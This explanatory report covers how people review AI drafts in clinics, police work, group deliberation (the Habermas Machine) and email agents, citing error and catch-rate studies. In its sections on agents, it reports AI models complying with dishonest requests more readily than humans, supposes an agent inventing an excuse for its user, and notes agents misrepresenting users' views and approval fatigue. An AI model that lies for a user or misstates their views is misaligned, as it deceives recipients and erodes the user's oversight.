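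*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed audit logs of staff activity in patient files at a large health system in New York City. Between October 2023 and August 2024, 75 staff used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. Better instructions to the AI raised the rate from 12% to 20%. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, which gave them more text to review. Staff who used drafts replied 6.76% sooner, but they chose when to use one and may have chosen mostly easy messages.

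A usage rate, like an edit rate, doesn't measure how well staff checked the drafts, because it doesn't count the errors left in the ones they used.

Other hospitals have had similar experiences. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists usage rates of 12%, 17.5% and 20%. At one hospital, staff used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. The review also covers an experiment with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Mass General Brigham, whose researchers ran the experiment, reports that 58% of the drafts were acceptable without editing. A reviewer would see about eight acceptable drafts for every dangerous one, and could easily come to trust the drafts. Newer models probably make fewer dangerous mistakes, which would also give reviewers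 less reason to stay alert.

### How much clinicians would have to edit

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, worked with 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a rural US health system. No clinician edited a draft in this study. Instead, models drafted replies to messages that a clinician had also answered, and a program compared the two replies sentence by sentence. It calculated two shares:

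precision = share of the draft that the clinician would keep

recall = share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains

The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either is low. If a draft has eight sentences, the clinician's reply has four, and two match, then precision is 25%, recall is 50% and the score is 33%. The researchers would interpret that score as a third less editing.

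The best models scored 25% to 26%. One clinician's reply, used as the draft for another, scored 24%, so much of the editing reflects differences between clinicians, not mistakes by the AI. But the AI drafts created a different kind of work. Drafts by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro contained 43% of what the clinician wrote, compared with 25% for a colleague's reply, but the clinician would have had to delete 80% of the draft.

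Nearly all of the 146,000 conversations served as training data, so the test was smaller than that figure suggests. The best scores come from 100 partly synthetic messages. On 300 real messages, the small models that a hospital could run on its own computers averaged 14% at most.

The drafts also contained few questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but only 2% of replies from the small models, used without special instructions or training, included such questions. The models' replies included a medical assessment 89% of the time and a treatment plan 82% of the time, compared with 34% and 19% for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who wrote about constant nausea. The AI suggested telling her that the medication might require a change in diet, while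 the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A draft without that question looks complete, so a hurried reviewer might send it.

Dartmouth's article also says physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would writing replies themselves. That may be true, but the study estimated edits and did not measure time. The article lists measuring time as future work.

### Visit notes

An AI scribe listens to a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note for the patient's record. The doctor then corrects and signs it. Other doctors may rely on the note for years, so an error can do harm long after the visit.

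In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians at UC Davis Health used an AI scribe for two months and rated 356 of its draft notes. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and details included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. They also rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. A mention that a patient could use a computer scored 1, and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not planned, scored 4. In 5.3% of the drafts, at least one error scored 4 or 5.

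These are only the errors the physicians noticed. Each physician rated notes from their own visits, typically about four hours later, and nobody compared the notes with recordings. If a physician had forgotten a symptom that the scribe also left out, the omission wasn't counted. The true error rates are probably higher, particularly for omissions.

Individual physicians changed, on average, between 1.9% and 69.3% of the AI's words, and 14.9% of the notes for which the vendor supplied data had no edits. Physicians may have read these unedited notes and found nothing to change, since they had no concerns about two-thirds of the drafts they rated.

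Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts with final notes from 200 visits at UC Irvine. Of 713 edits, 40.0% concerned tests, procedures and orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses (one edit could concern several). One clinician changed an epilepsy drug dose from "one pump" to "500 mg". Only 4.1% of edits changed how certain a statement was, such as "due to" becoming "likely due to". The AI scribes may preserve certainty well, or clinicians may overlook the kind of change in certainty that Belem and colleagues often found in AI rewrites. The sample contained only notes that clinicians had edited, and it does not show what they missed.

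### Why omissions are hard to find

A false sentence can contradict what the doctor remembers, but a missing symptom, like a missing precedent in a legal draft, leaves no trace on the page. For this reason, omissions may be particularly difficult to identify, according to *For the record*, a review of 57 studies (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026).

In the cited research, AI scribes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts and invented 1.47% of the sentences in the notes. Of the invented sentences, 44% could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Reviewers therefore need to look for both. In the earlier study of AI-drafted messages, physicians caught omissions and plain errors about equally often, but a short message is easier to check against its source than a note on a whole consultation.

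O'Kane and colleagues also cite evidence that review can work well. It cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, which a reader can spot without remembering the visit.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) checked what happened to individual errors in AI drafts. Six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, first by hand and then from AI drafts. The drafts cut the median writing time from 69.5 to 32 seconds. One draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the physicians removed this, but the least experienced one left it in.

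One invented procedure is far too little evidence to establish a catch rate. The physicians had also written up the same 50 cases by hand first, with only an hour's break between sessions, so they knew the cases better than a doctor at the end of a shift might. The drafts also contained six omissions. The same item was missing from 21 of the 36 notes that physicians wrote by hand for those cases, which suggests that they considered most of the omitted details unimportant.

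Three other physicians, who didn't know which notes had been edited, rated the unedited drafts slightly higher for completeness and correctness than the edited versions. The edited notes were more concise, but reviewers can also delete correct information.

### When the interpreter makes the mistake

Sometimes the reviewer has no way to notice an error. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), medical students acted out five consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient. The person playing the interpreter made 20 scripted mistakes. One AI scribe repeated 11 of them (55%) in its notes, and another repeated 12 (60%).

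The scribes carried over most of the mistakes in the patient's speech (8 and 10 out of 10) but few of those in the clinician's (3 and 2 out of 10). In one scene, the caregiver said in Spanish that the patient coughed at night and wheezed, but the interpreter left out the wheezing. One scribe still recorded it, presumably from the Spanish. The other didn't, and a clinician who spoke no Spanish would not have noticed the omission in its note.

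The experiment didn't compare the scribes' notes with notes written by people. A clinician who relied on the interpreter would presumably have made the same omission, so the results don't show that scribes make interpreted visits less safe. The rates are also rough because there were only 20 scripted mistakes. If the researchers had classified a few borderline cases differently, the rates would have been 45% and 55%.

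A correct note can also hide a misunderstanding. In one scene, the clinician warned against using a steroid cream for more than ten days, but the interpreter didn't pass this on. One scribe's note included the ten-day limit, which counted as a success because the interpreter's error hadn't carried over into the note. But the patient never heard the limit, and anyone who read the note would assume that they had. Checking the note wouldn't reveal this, so the clinician would have to ask the patient to repeat the instructions.

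### Time saved and errors caught

Most evaluations of deployed AI tools measure how much time the AI saves, not how many errors reviewers catch. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) make this point about AI scribes in *From authoring to editing*, citing an evaluation of 8,581 clinicians at five academic health centres. Clinicians who adopted a scribe saved an average of 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled time, while doctors still in training saved 94 minutes. Doctors in training have the most to gain from a scribe but may be the least able to spot its errors, and Raka and colleagues found no study that had measured whether they spot them.

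Time is easy to measure because the software already records it, but counting missed errors requires knowing where the errors are. Time savings are hard to interpret without knowing the share of errors caught, since a doctor can save a lot of time by not reading the draft.

### Police reports

Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, turns the recording of an incident into a draft report. Axon claims that it halves the time officers need to write one, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026). Departments in Colorado told Westword that it frees up 30% to 40% of an officer's time, but police in Anchorage, Alaska, gave it up after a three-month trial in which it saved them no time, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). Still, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) describes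 a small but growing number of departments using AI in that state, and a county prosecutor who urges caution.

EFF, a US group that campaigns for digital rights, explains that Draft One works from what people say in the recording and does not process the video. If a man silently drops a bag behind a car, the draft won't mention it unless someone describes it aloud. The officer who was there has to notice the omission.

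The software offers several safeguards:

- **Blanks to fill.** The draft contains bracketed gaps where the officer should add details. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation, describes these as one of two safeguards against AI errors. According to Police Magazine, officers have to deal with every gap, but they may simply delete it.
- **Planted errors.** The software can insert a nonsensical sentence that the officer must find and delete before filing the report.
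- **Sign-off.** The officer has to confirm that the report is accurate.
- **Limits on use.** Axon restricts drafts to minor incidents and charges by default.

Police departments can turn off the planted sentences. Westword found that the Colorado departments in Arvada and Westminster had done so, while those in Frederick and Wheat Ridge used them. No national count exists.

Even when it is on, this safeguard can show that an officer has read the report, but not that they have compared it with what happened. An officer can spot a nonsensical sentence about a flying car without remembering the traffic stop. A harder test would change "he said he hadn't been drinking" to "he said he had been drinking". But this would be dangerous in a real report, because an officer who missed the change would sign a false statement.

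The blanks work a little better against omissions, since they show the officer that something may be missing. But the software can only insert a blank where it has detected a gap.

Departments can't easily check afterwards how well officers reviewed their drafts. Axon states that it logs each use of Draft One "without storing the draft itself". Without the draft, nobody can tell which errors the AI made and which of them the officer corrected. The tool's usage reports count how many drafts each officer generates and submits, but they don't show how carefully the officer reviewed them.

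Some departments have also made AI-drafted reports harder to find. A sergeant in Frederick told Axon that the department could identify these reports while an automatic disclosure was on, but not after switching it off, according to the emails EFF reported on. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) describes documents that show other agencies doing the same. A department that wants to audit its AI reports should at least keep a list of them and a copy of each draft.

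### Sorting messages by harm and setting review time

Hospitals and police departments can't check every draft with the same care, so they should first sort drafts by how much harm an uncorrected error could do. The severity scale that Taylor and colleagues used can serve as a model because it rates errors by their consequences rather than their likelihood or size.

| Possible harm | Message to a patient | Police report | Review |
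|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Directions to the clinic | A lost umbrella | Read it once and check names, dates and places |
| Medium | An explanation of a normal test result | Shoplifting without an arrest | Compare each claim with the patient's file or the recording |
| High | A new symptom or a change of dose | An arrest or use of force | Note the key facts before opening the draft, then check every claim and look for anything missing |

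The most serious sentence in a patient's message should decide its category. A request for a repeat prescription belongs in the most urgent category if its last line mentions chest pain. Software can help sort messages, and *OPTIC* (2025) describes a system for this that learned from labels supplied by GPT-4. But a person should regularly read a sample of the messages the software classifies as harmless.

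The next step is to set aside enough time for review. Suppose a clinic answers 100 messages a day, of which 60 are low-harm, 30 medium and 10 high. If it allows 20 seconds to check each low-harm draft, 90 seconds for each medium one and five minutes for each high one, review takes 115 minutes a day. If the staff could write all 100 replies themselves in 125 minutes, the AI saves only ten minutes. The clinic might then decide to use drafts only for the low-harm messages, where checking is quick. It shouldn't count on saving an hour, because staff would have to skip checks to do so.

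### Planting errors and computing the catch rate

A clinic can measure its catch rate, the share of known errors that reviewers correct, by planting errors in real drafts. It removes patients' names, has an expert correct the drafts, and then puts significant errors in some of them. These should resemble the AI's real mistakes, such as a wrong dose, an invented procedure or a missing symptom. The other drafts stay correct so that the clinic can also count needless changes.

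Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which drafts belong to one. A planted error must never reach a patient, so the safest place for the test is a separate inbox that is isolated from live patient records, like the one in *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*. But reviewers may be more careful in an obvious test than on a busy afternoon. The clinic can reduce this problem by giving reviewers the usual time and planting errors in only a small share of the drafts, because someone who expects a mistake in every second draft will look harder.

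The catch rate makes it possible to estimate how many serious errors get through:

serious errors sent = drafts used × share with a serious error × (1 − catch rate)

If staff use 1,000 drafts, 5% contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, then 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 20 errors go out. The 5% is invented, but it is close to the 5.3% the UC Davis physicians found in visit notes. Only drafts that staff use count, so if the AI writes 1,000 drafts and staff use a fifth of them, as in New York, about four errors go out, assuming the drafts they choose are no better than the rest.

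Suppose reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted errors. The catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. At those rates, if 1,000 drafts contained 50 serious errors, between 9 and 23 of them would be sent. The clinic would need roughly 320 planted errors to narrow the interval to about five points either way. It could spread these across several months and many reviewers, but it should not judge one nurse on the basis of only five errors.

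The total can also hide a weakness. Those 28 catches might consist of 18 out of 20 false statements (90%) but only 10 out of 20 omissions (50%). In that case, having reviewers list the patient's main complaints before they open the draft would be more useful than additional general training.

### Acting on the catch rate

A clinic can reduce the 20 errors by improving either the drafts or the review. Halving the share of drafts with serious errors to 2.5% would cut the number to 10, and so would raising the catch rate from 60% to 80%. But better drafts might lower the catch rate if reviewers become less careful when they see fewer mistakes, so the clinic has to repeat the test after each major update to the AI.

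Before the first test, it should decide what result would make it stop using drafts for a category. A reasonable standard is how often staff make serious errors when they write without AI, since doctors' own summaries also contained mistakes in the comparison by Shemtob and colleagues. A rate of 20 serious errors per 1,000 replies with AI drafts would be an improvement if unaided replies would contain 25, but if they would contain only five, the drafts would be doing harm, however much time they save.

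Reviewers should also see their own results. Raka and colleagues suggest that doctors in training rate their confidence in a review and then compare that rating with the number of errors they caught. A reviewer who was sure of having found every error but missed half learns more from this comparison than from a general warning about AI mistakes.

Police departments could run the same test with recordings of training exercises. Officers would take part in a staged traffic stop, receive a draft with a few planted errors and correct it before signing. The trainers would have to save the draft themselves so they could compare it with the signed version and see whether the officer had, for example, corrected "had been drinking" to "hadn't been drinking".

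## Keeping people in charge when AI speaks for them

A doctor or police officer can edit an AI draft before signing it. But in some uses of AI, no person writes or edits the final text, such as when a mediating AI combines several people's views into one statement, or when an agent sends messages while its user is doing something else. People can keep control in both cases, but only at certain points, and many don't use the control they have.

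### How an AI drafts a group statement

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on UK residents in groups of about five. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, but never spoke to each other directly. Each question took about 15 minutes:

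1. Each participant writes a private opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model writes candidate statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A reward model reads each opinion and predicts how its author would rank the candidates.
4. A program counts the predicted rankings like votes and passes on the statements that do best.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
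6. Each participant writes a private critique of the winner.
7. The system writes and selects revised statements, using the opinions, the first winner and the critiques.
8. The participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Suppose Dana's team of five uses such a tool to decide who writes the Friday report. Statement A says that everyone takes turns. Statement B says that everyone takes turns except people with a client call that day. Statement C says that one person always writes it for extra pay. The reward model predicts that two colleagues would rank the statements A, B, C, two others C, B, A, and Dana B, A, C. By these rankings, B beats both A and C by three to two in head-to-head votes. The Habermas Machine's counting rule therefore picks B, although only Dana ranks it first.

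If the reward model doesn't account for Dana's condition and predicts that she would rank the statements A, B, C, then A beats both B and C by three to two, and the team might never see B. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), this simulated election contributed more to the statements' popularity than any other part of the system. Participants can't see the election, so they can't correct a wrong prediction.

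### How well it worked

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. These mediators received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but people still agreed with them more when the researchers adjusted for length. The machine's lead is modest, and professional mediators might have done better.

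Participants preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. To test whether people liked the revision simply because they had put more work into it, the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that wasn't given them. Participants ranked the statements that took account of the critiques higher.

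The process also changed what people thought. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions.

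Opinions converged by a similar amount in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement, so any good mediator, human or AI, may be enough to produce this effect.

A shift in opinion may also be a sign that a tool is biased. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements favoured it, and found no clear link. The check can't rule out a small effect, and it would miss bias in the choice of arguments.

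### Minority views

A mediator could win approval by writing what the majority thinks. To test for this, the researchers used an embedding model to place each opinion and each statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated how much weight the statement gave to the minority:

statement's position = w × minority's average position + (1 − w) × majority's average position

Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their weight w in the first statements was also 0.29. If the minority's position is 0.2 and the majority's is 0.8, that weight puts the statement at about 0.63. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, which would move the statement to about 0.58.

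The participants themselves moved more often toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A weight of 0.36 also describes only a text's general stance, so a statement could still leave out the one condition that mattered to a member.

The reward model may also be less accurate for some people than for others. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, which would make those people's votes less accurate. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings. Dana, for example, would see "We think you prefer A" and could change it to B before the count.

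### Who sets the aim

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) objects that the system's designers decided too much in advance. An AI generated the questions from the designers' examples, and the designers removed any questions they thought likely to provoke offensive comments. Participants act only four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate, and they never have to defend their views to one another. Most importantly, the procedure always ends with a group statement, so a group can't conclude that its differences are irreconcilable.

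Palomo Hernández acknowledges that the first objection applies more to the experiment than to the machine, because a group could choose its own question. The objection about agreement is harder to answer. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar argument by another critic, Volpe, that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not its goal.

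Tessler, Evans and colleagues reply that common ground need not mean that everyone holds the same view. A statement can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and it is a proposal that people can reject. But in the experiment's last choice, between two statements, participants could rate both low but could not choose neither. Adding a "neither" option would be easy and would show how often people want it.

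A statement that everybody accepts may also decide very little. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of absent users and count rankings by the same rule as the Habermas Machine. Two AI judges compared ten methods and found the site's winning statements the most representative, but scored them only 1.5 and 2.2 out of 5 for readiness to put into practice. Statements from a single AI prompt asking for something specific scored 2.9 and 3.9, although one of the judges found them far less representative. Dana's team could agree that "the report should be shared fairly" and still have nobody to write it on Friday.

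### Whether the agreement lasts

Nobody knows how long the new agreement lasts, because Tessler and colleagues surveyed people only immediately before and after each session. Participants also had nothing to lose by compromising. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say it is still unknown whether people would take part in good faith when the result matters politically, and whether they would still trust the system during a political dispute. People might also learn to exaggerate their opinions to move the statement closer to their own view.

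Larger groups would make the result harder to check, because few people would compare a statement with a thousand opinions as they might with five. Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the tables' statements ten at a time. People could inspect the statement at every level, so Dana could at least see whether her condition was dropped at her own table or in a later merge.

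### Newer tests of AI in group discussions

An AI can also help a group without writing its conclusion. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose the best of three job candidates in a text chat. Each member had some facts the others lacked, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so a group had to pool its information to find the best one. In some groups, GPT-5 summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members or argued against an early consensus. It did not know the facts about the candidates.

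All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of groups without the AI and 56.5% of groups with it. The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. When it wrote to the whole group, members revealed more of the private facts about the best candidate (2.3 on average, versus 1.7 without it).

Part of the gain may come from groups agreeing more readily, whether or not they were right. A group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with the AI. We would also need to know how often groups agreed on the wrong candidate to tell how much of the gain came from better judgement.

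*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 879 people in groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide a budget among charities, with $7,200 of real donations at stake. AI facilitation did not reliably increase agreement, but it shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points, or $55 of a $1,000 budget. These shifts were found in an exploratory analysis and need to be confirmed in another experiment.

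People still preferred having the facilitator, mostly because they felt it included everyone. But the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal with it than without it. People also trusted the process more in the conditions where the AI steered the money. An operator that asked only whether users felt heard would have missed both problems.

People wrote their own messages in the discussions these facilitators joined, and also in the chat groups that the suggestions made less segregated by opinion. People in such groups can contradict the AI at any time, whereas participants in the Habermas Machine's procedure have to wait for the next step.

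### Which steps are real checks

| Step in the Habermas Machine | What participants control | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Nothing in the experiments | Which questions the designers removed |
| Writing opinions | Their own words | Whether the AI understands them |
| Writing and selecting candidates | Nothing | The predicted rankings and the rejected candidates |
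| Ranking | The order of the statements they see | Whether a better statement existed |
| Critique | What they object to and why | How much weight their objection receives |
| Final choice | Which of two statements they prefer | What would happen if they chose neither |

The critique is the strongest check, because participants use their own words and the controlled experiment showed that their critiques changed the result. Ranking is weaker for someone in a minority. Dana has only one vote in five, so statement A can win without including her condition, but in a critique she can write, "I agreed only if someone covers my client calls."

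Even then, the revised statement might leave out Dana's condition. Before publishing anything, a tool could also ask each member whether the statement describes their position correctly. Dana could answer no without blocking the decision, and the tool would have to correct the text or record that she disagrees. Nobody has tested this step, but it separates losing a vote, which is normal in group decisions, from having the AI misrepresent her.

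### Speaking up through a machine

Sometimes only one person needs the AI to speak. Dana may think her team's plan is bad but not want to contradict her manager in a meeting. *Can You Say This for Me?* (Shen, McMahan and colleagues, 2026) describes SecondVoice, a system built for such moments. Everyone in the room wears a headset and sees an animated character, Bob, at the table. A participant privately chooses whether to question, challenge, agree or suggest, picks a topic, and then selects one of three points the AI offers. Bob waits for a pause and makes the point without saying who chose it.

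Sixteen students in four groups tried both SecondVoice and an anonymous text board. Eight used SecondVoice for something they did not say aloud, and three used the board this way, but the difference may be due to chance. Bob spoke 13 times, and related discussion followed within 20 seconds four of those times. One student said that text on the board was "pretty easy to overlook", but that the group couldn't overlook someone speaking.

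However, the user checks the point too early. After the user confirms it, the AI rewords it to fit the conversation, and the user first hears the final wording when everyone else does. In one case, Bob expanded a student's point into a longer claim, which the student rated as only partly correct. The system asked for this rating in private and offered no way to retract the claim publicly. Showing users the final wording before the AI says it would let them catch such errors, but it would also add a delay, and participants already complained that Bob sometimes raised his hand after the group had decided.

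Speaking through a proxy can also make one person's opinion look like two people's. One student said aloud that a candidate looked ideal, then used Bob to agree. The others couldn't tell that both comments came from the same person. Barring Bob from repeating a position that the message's author has already taken aloud would prevent this, but it would also block some legitimate follow-ups.

Hiding who wrote a message may protect the writer but may also leave them feeling ignored. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 people in South Korea, in groups of three seniors and one junior. When the AI reworded the junior's private objections and posted them, juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine. When the AI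 posted its own counterarguments, juniors were more satisfied and the atmosphere improved.

The design may have contributed to this. In the similar set-up of *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, the seniors didn't know that the junior could send messages through the AI. They might have taken the objections more seriously if they had known a colleague could be behind them. But in a group with only one junior, telling them would have made the author easy to guess.

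### When an agent sends the messages

When an AI agent handles Dana's email, the people it writes to may never learn what she told it. She can control it by approving each message before it is sent, setting limits in advance, or reading a log and undoing mistakes.

Companies have required users to approve an AI's riskiest actions. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the agent asked users for confirmation before taking actions with real consequences, such as purchases, and users had to keep watching while it sent email. Such rules change often, so users may want to check their tool's settings before connecting it to an inbox.

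A request for approval doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Many of these approvals may have been careful, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Approving a command also differs from approving an email. But if nearly every request deserves approval, people learn to approve without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. The freelancers who sent most of their AI-drafted cover letters within a minute also had little time to check them.

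Limits don't depend on Dana's attention at the moment of sending. She could allow the agent to confirm meetings during working hours but not to accept new tasks, write to people she has never written to, or mention money. The software should enforce these limits by blocking any message that breaks them, because an AI model can misread or ignore a written instruction.

A negotiation needs limits on the whole exchange. Suppose Dana's agent is selling her bicycle and writes "Could you collect it on Saturday?" and "Yes, I can include the lock." Each message looks harmless, but together they may commit her to a sale. She could set a minimum price and require her approval before any final agreement, even if the message that completes it seems minor.

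### Logs and undoing mistakes

A log of what an agent does for its user helps only if someone reads it. On Habermolt, an agent interviews its user, stores what it learns and then submits opinions to debates while the user is away. Users can edit or withdraw everything, and a weekly email shows them the action that an AI judge rates most likely to misrepresent them. Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion.

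The other 83 may have been satisfied, but there are signs that some opinions needed correcting. Opinions that agents submitted on their own were more alike (a similarity of 0.745) than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". The agents may have been giving the AI model's usual answer instead of their users' views. But the interviewed users may have been a more varied group, and agents wrote only 33 opinions after interviews.

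Corrections also didn't change the opinions an agent had already given. When a user corrected one, the agent could only update what it remembered for future debates. The busier the agent, the more old opinions the user would have to find and fix. Low and colleagues also suggest asking users whether "my agent got this wrong" or "I have changed my mind", because only the first answer means the agent made an error.

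Mistakes are harder to fix in an email than on a website, because Dana can't edit a message that her manager has already read. An outbox that holds messages for ten minutes lets her stop one if she looks in time. After that, she can only send a correction. A useful log would link each message to the instruction behind it and list everyone who received it, so that she knows whom to write to.

### Vague goals and dishonest results

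The instructions can also weaken control. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw the results of die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it by writing a rule for each number, choosing examples for it to learn from, or turning a dial between accuracy and profit.

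About 95% of people were honest when they reported the numbers themselves, compared with about 75% when they had to write explicit rules and 12% to 16% when they could turn the dial. The dial let them profit from a lie without telling the machine to lie. In further studies with written instructions, AI models were far more likely than human helpers to carry out a fully dishonest request. Explicitly forbidding the specific form of cheating reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

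Reporting die rolls for small payments is very different from writing to a manager Dana will meet again. But the instructions people give to agents often resemble the dial. If Dana types "get me out of the Friday report", the agent might invent a medical appointment, and she could benefit from the lie without having asked for it.

An agent given such a goal could ask Dana what it may say: "Can I tell your manager that you have a client call? Is that true?" It would then use only reasons she has confirmed. In a negotiation, it would ask whether she really has another buyer before mentioning one. She could still lie, as about a quarter of the people who wrote explicit rules did, but she would have to do it knowingly. The log would also record whether a false claim came from her or the agent, which matters for deciding who is liable.

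### Approving every message or only the risky ones

Suppose Dana's agent prepares 50 messages a day. Thirty-five are routine, such as "Thanks, received". Ten are medium-risk because they contain facts or arrangements that would be a nuisance to get wrong, and five are high-risk because they contain a promise, a refusal or an amount of money. A careful check takes 30 seconds for a routine message, one minute for a medium-risk one and two minutes for a high-risk one.

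She could check all 50 carefully, approve all 50 after a five-second glance, or check only the 15 that matter and let the agent send the rest. In the last case, she also reads five of the routine messages each day after the agent has sent them, to see whether her limits work. Assume that 2% of messages in each group contain an error, and that a careful check catches 80% of errors and a glance 30%. These numbers are invented, but they show what each choice costs:

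| | All 50, carefully | All 50, at a glance | By risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per day | 37.5 minutes | About 4 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| Routine errors sent in 100 days | 14 | 49 | 70 |
| Medium-risk errors sent | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| High-risk errors sent | 2 | 7 | 2 |

Approval by risk lets through the most errors in total, but almost all of them are in messages where a mistake would do little harm. It stops as many serious errors as checking everything carefully and takes 15 minutes less per day. Checking all 50 messages carefully would be better if Dana kept it up, but by the end of the week she may only be glancing at them, and would then send more than three times as many serious errors.

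The method depends on sorting the messages correctly. If the agent treats one high-risk message in ten as routine, the number of serious errors sent in 100 days rises from two to about three. Dana should set simple rules that require the agent to ask her about borderline messages, even those it classifies as harmless. If her daily sample turns up a promise among the routine messages, she should tighten the rules before the agent sends any more messages.

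## Disclosure, responsibility and legal duties to review

Even if Dana checks every message her agent sends, her manager may not know that an AI wrote them. She could add a line such as "Drafted with AI, checked by me." This disclosure would give her manager a reason to ask what she really meant, but it might also make her look lazy or insincere.

### What disclosure does to trust in the sender

The first experiments on how disclosing AI authorship affects trust predate ChatGPT. In *How the Perception that Profile Text was Written by AI Affects Trustworthiness*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) had people rate Airbnb hosts by their profiles, all of which humans had written. People who believed that AI had written every profile gave an average trust rating of 66.6 out of 100, the same as people who believed the hosts had written them. Labelling a profile as AI-generated lowered the host's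 rating only when people thought they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles, and then by about four points.

Most inboxes now contain such a mixture. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 US adults an AI-generated email, such as a thank-you note or a cover letter. They varied what people knew about its origin and combined ratings of ten traits into a standardised score:

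| What readers were told | Average impression of the sender |
|---|---|
| The sender wrote it | +0.39 |
| Nothing about AI | +0.43 |
| The sender may have used AI | +0.13 |
| AI wrote it | −0.94 |

Senders who said nothing about AI made as good an impression as those who had supposedly written every word. When Zhu and Molnar raised the possibility of AI, readers became a little more critical. If their impression was a weighted average of the two certain cases, the implied probability p that AI wrote the message follows from

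0.13 = p × (−0.94) + (1 − p) × 0.39

which gives a p of about 19%. Zhu and Molnar consider this naive, because 46% of the participants had used AI for a message in the previous two weeks. But that is a share of people, not of messages. Participants had used AI for messages on only 2.25 of the 14 days on average, so 19% may be a reasonable guess. The stronger evidence of naivety is that people who were told nothing seemed not to consider AI at all. Molnar reports in The Conversation that frequent AI users were just as unsuspecting.

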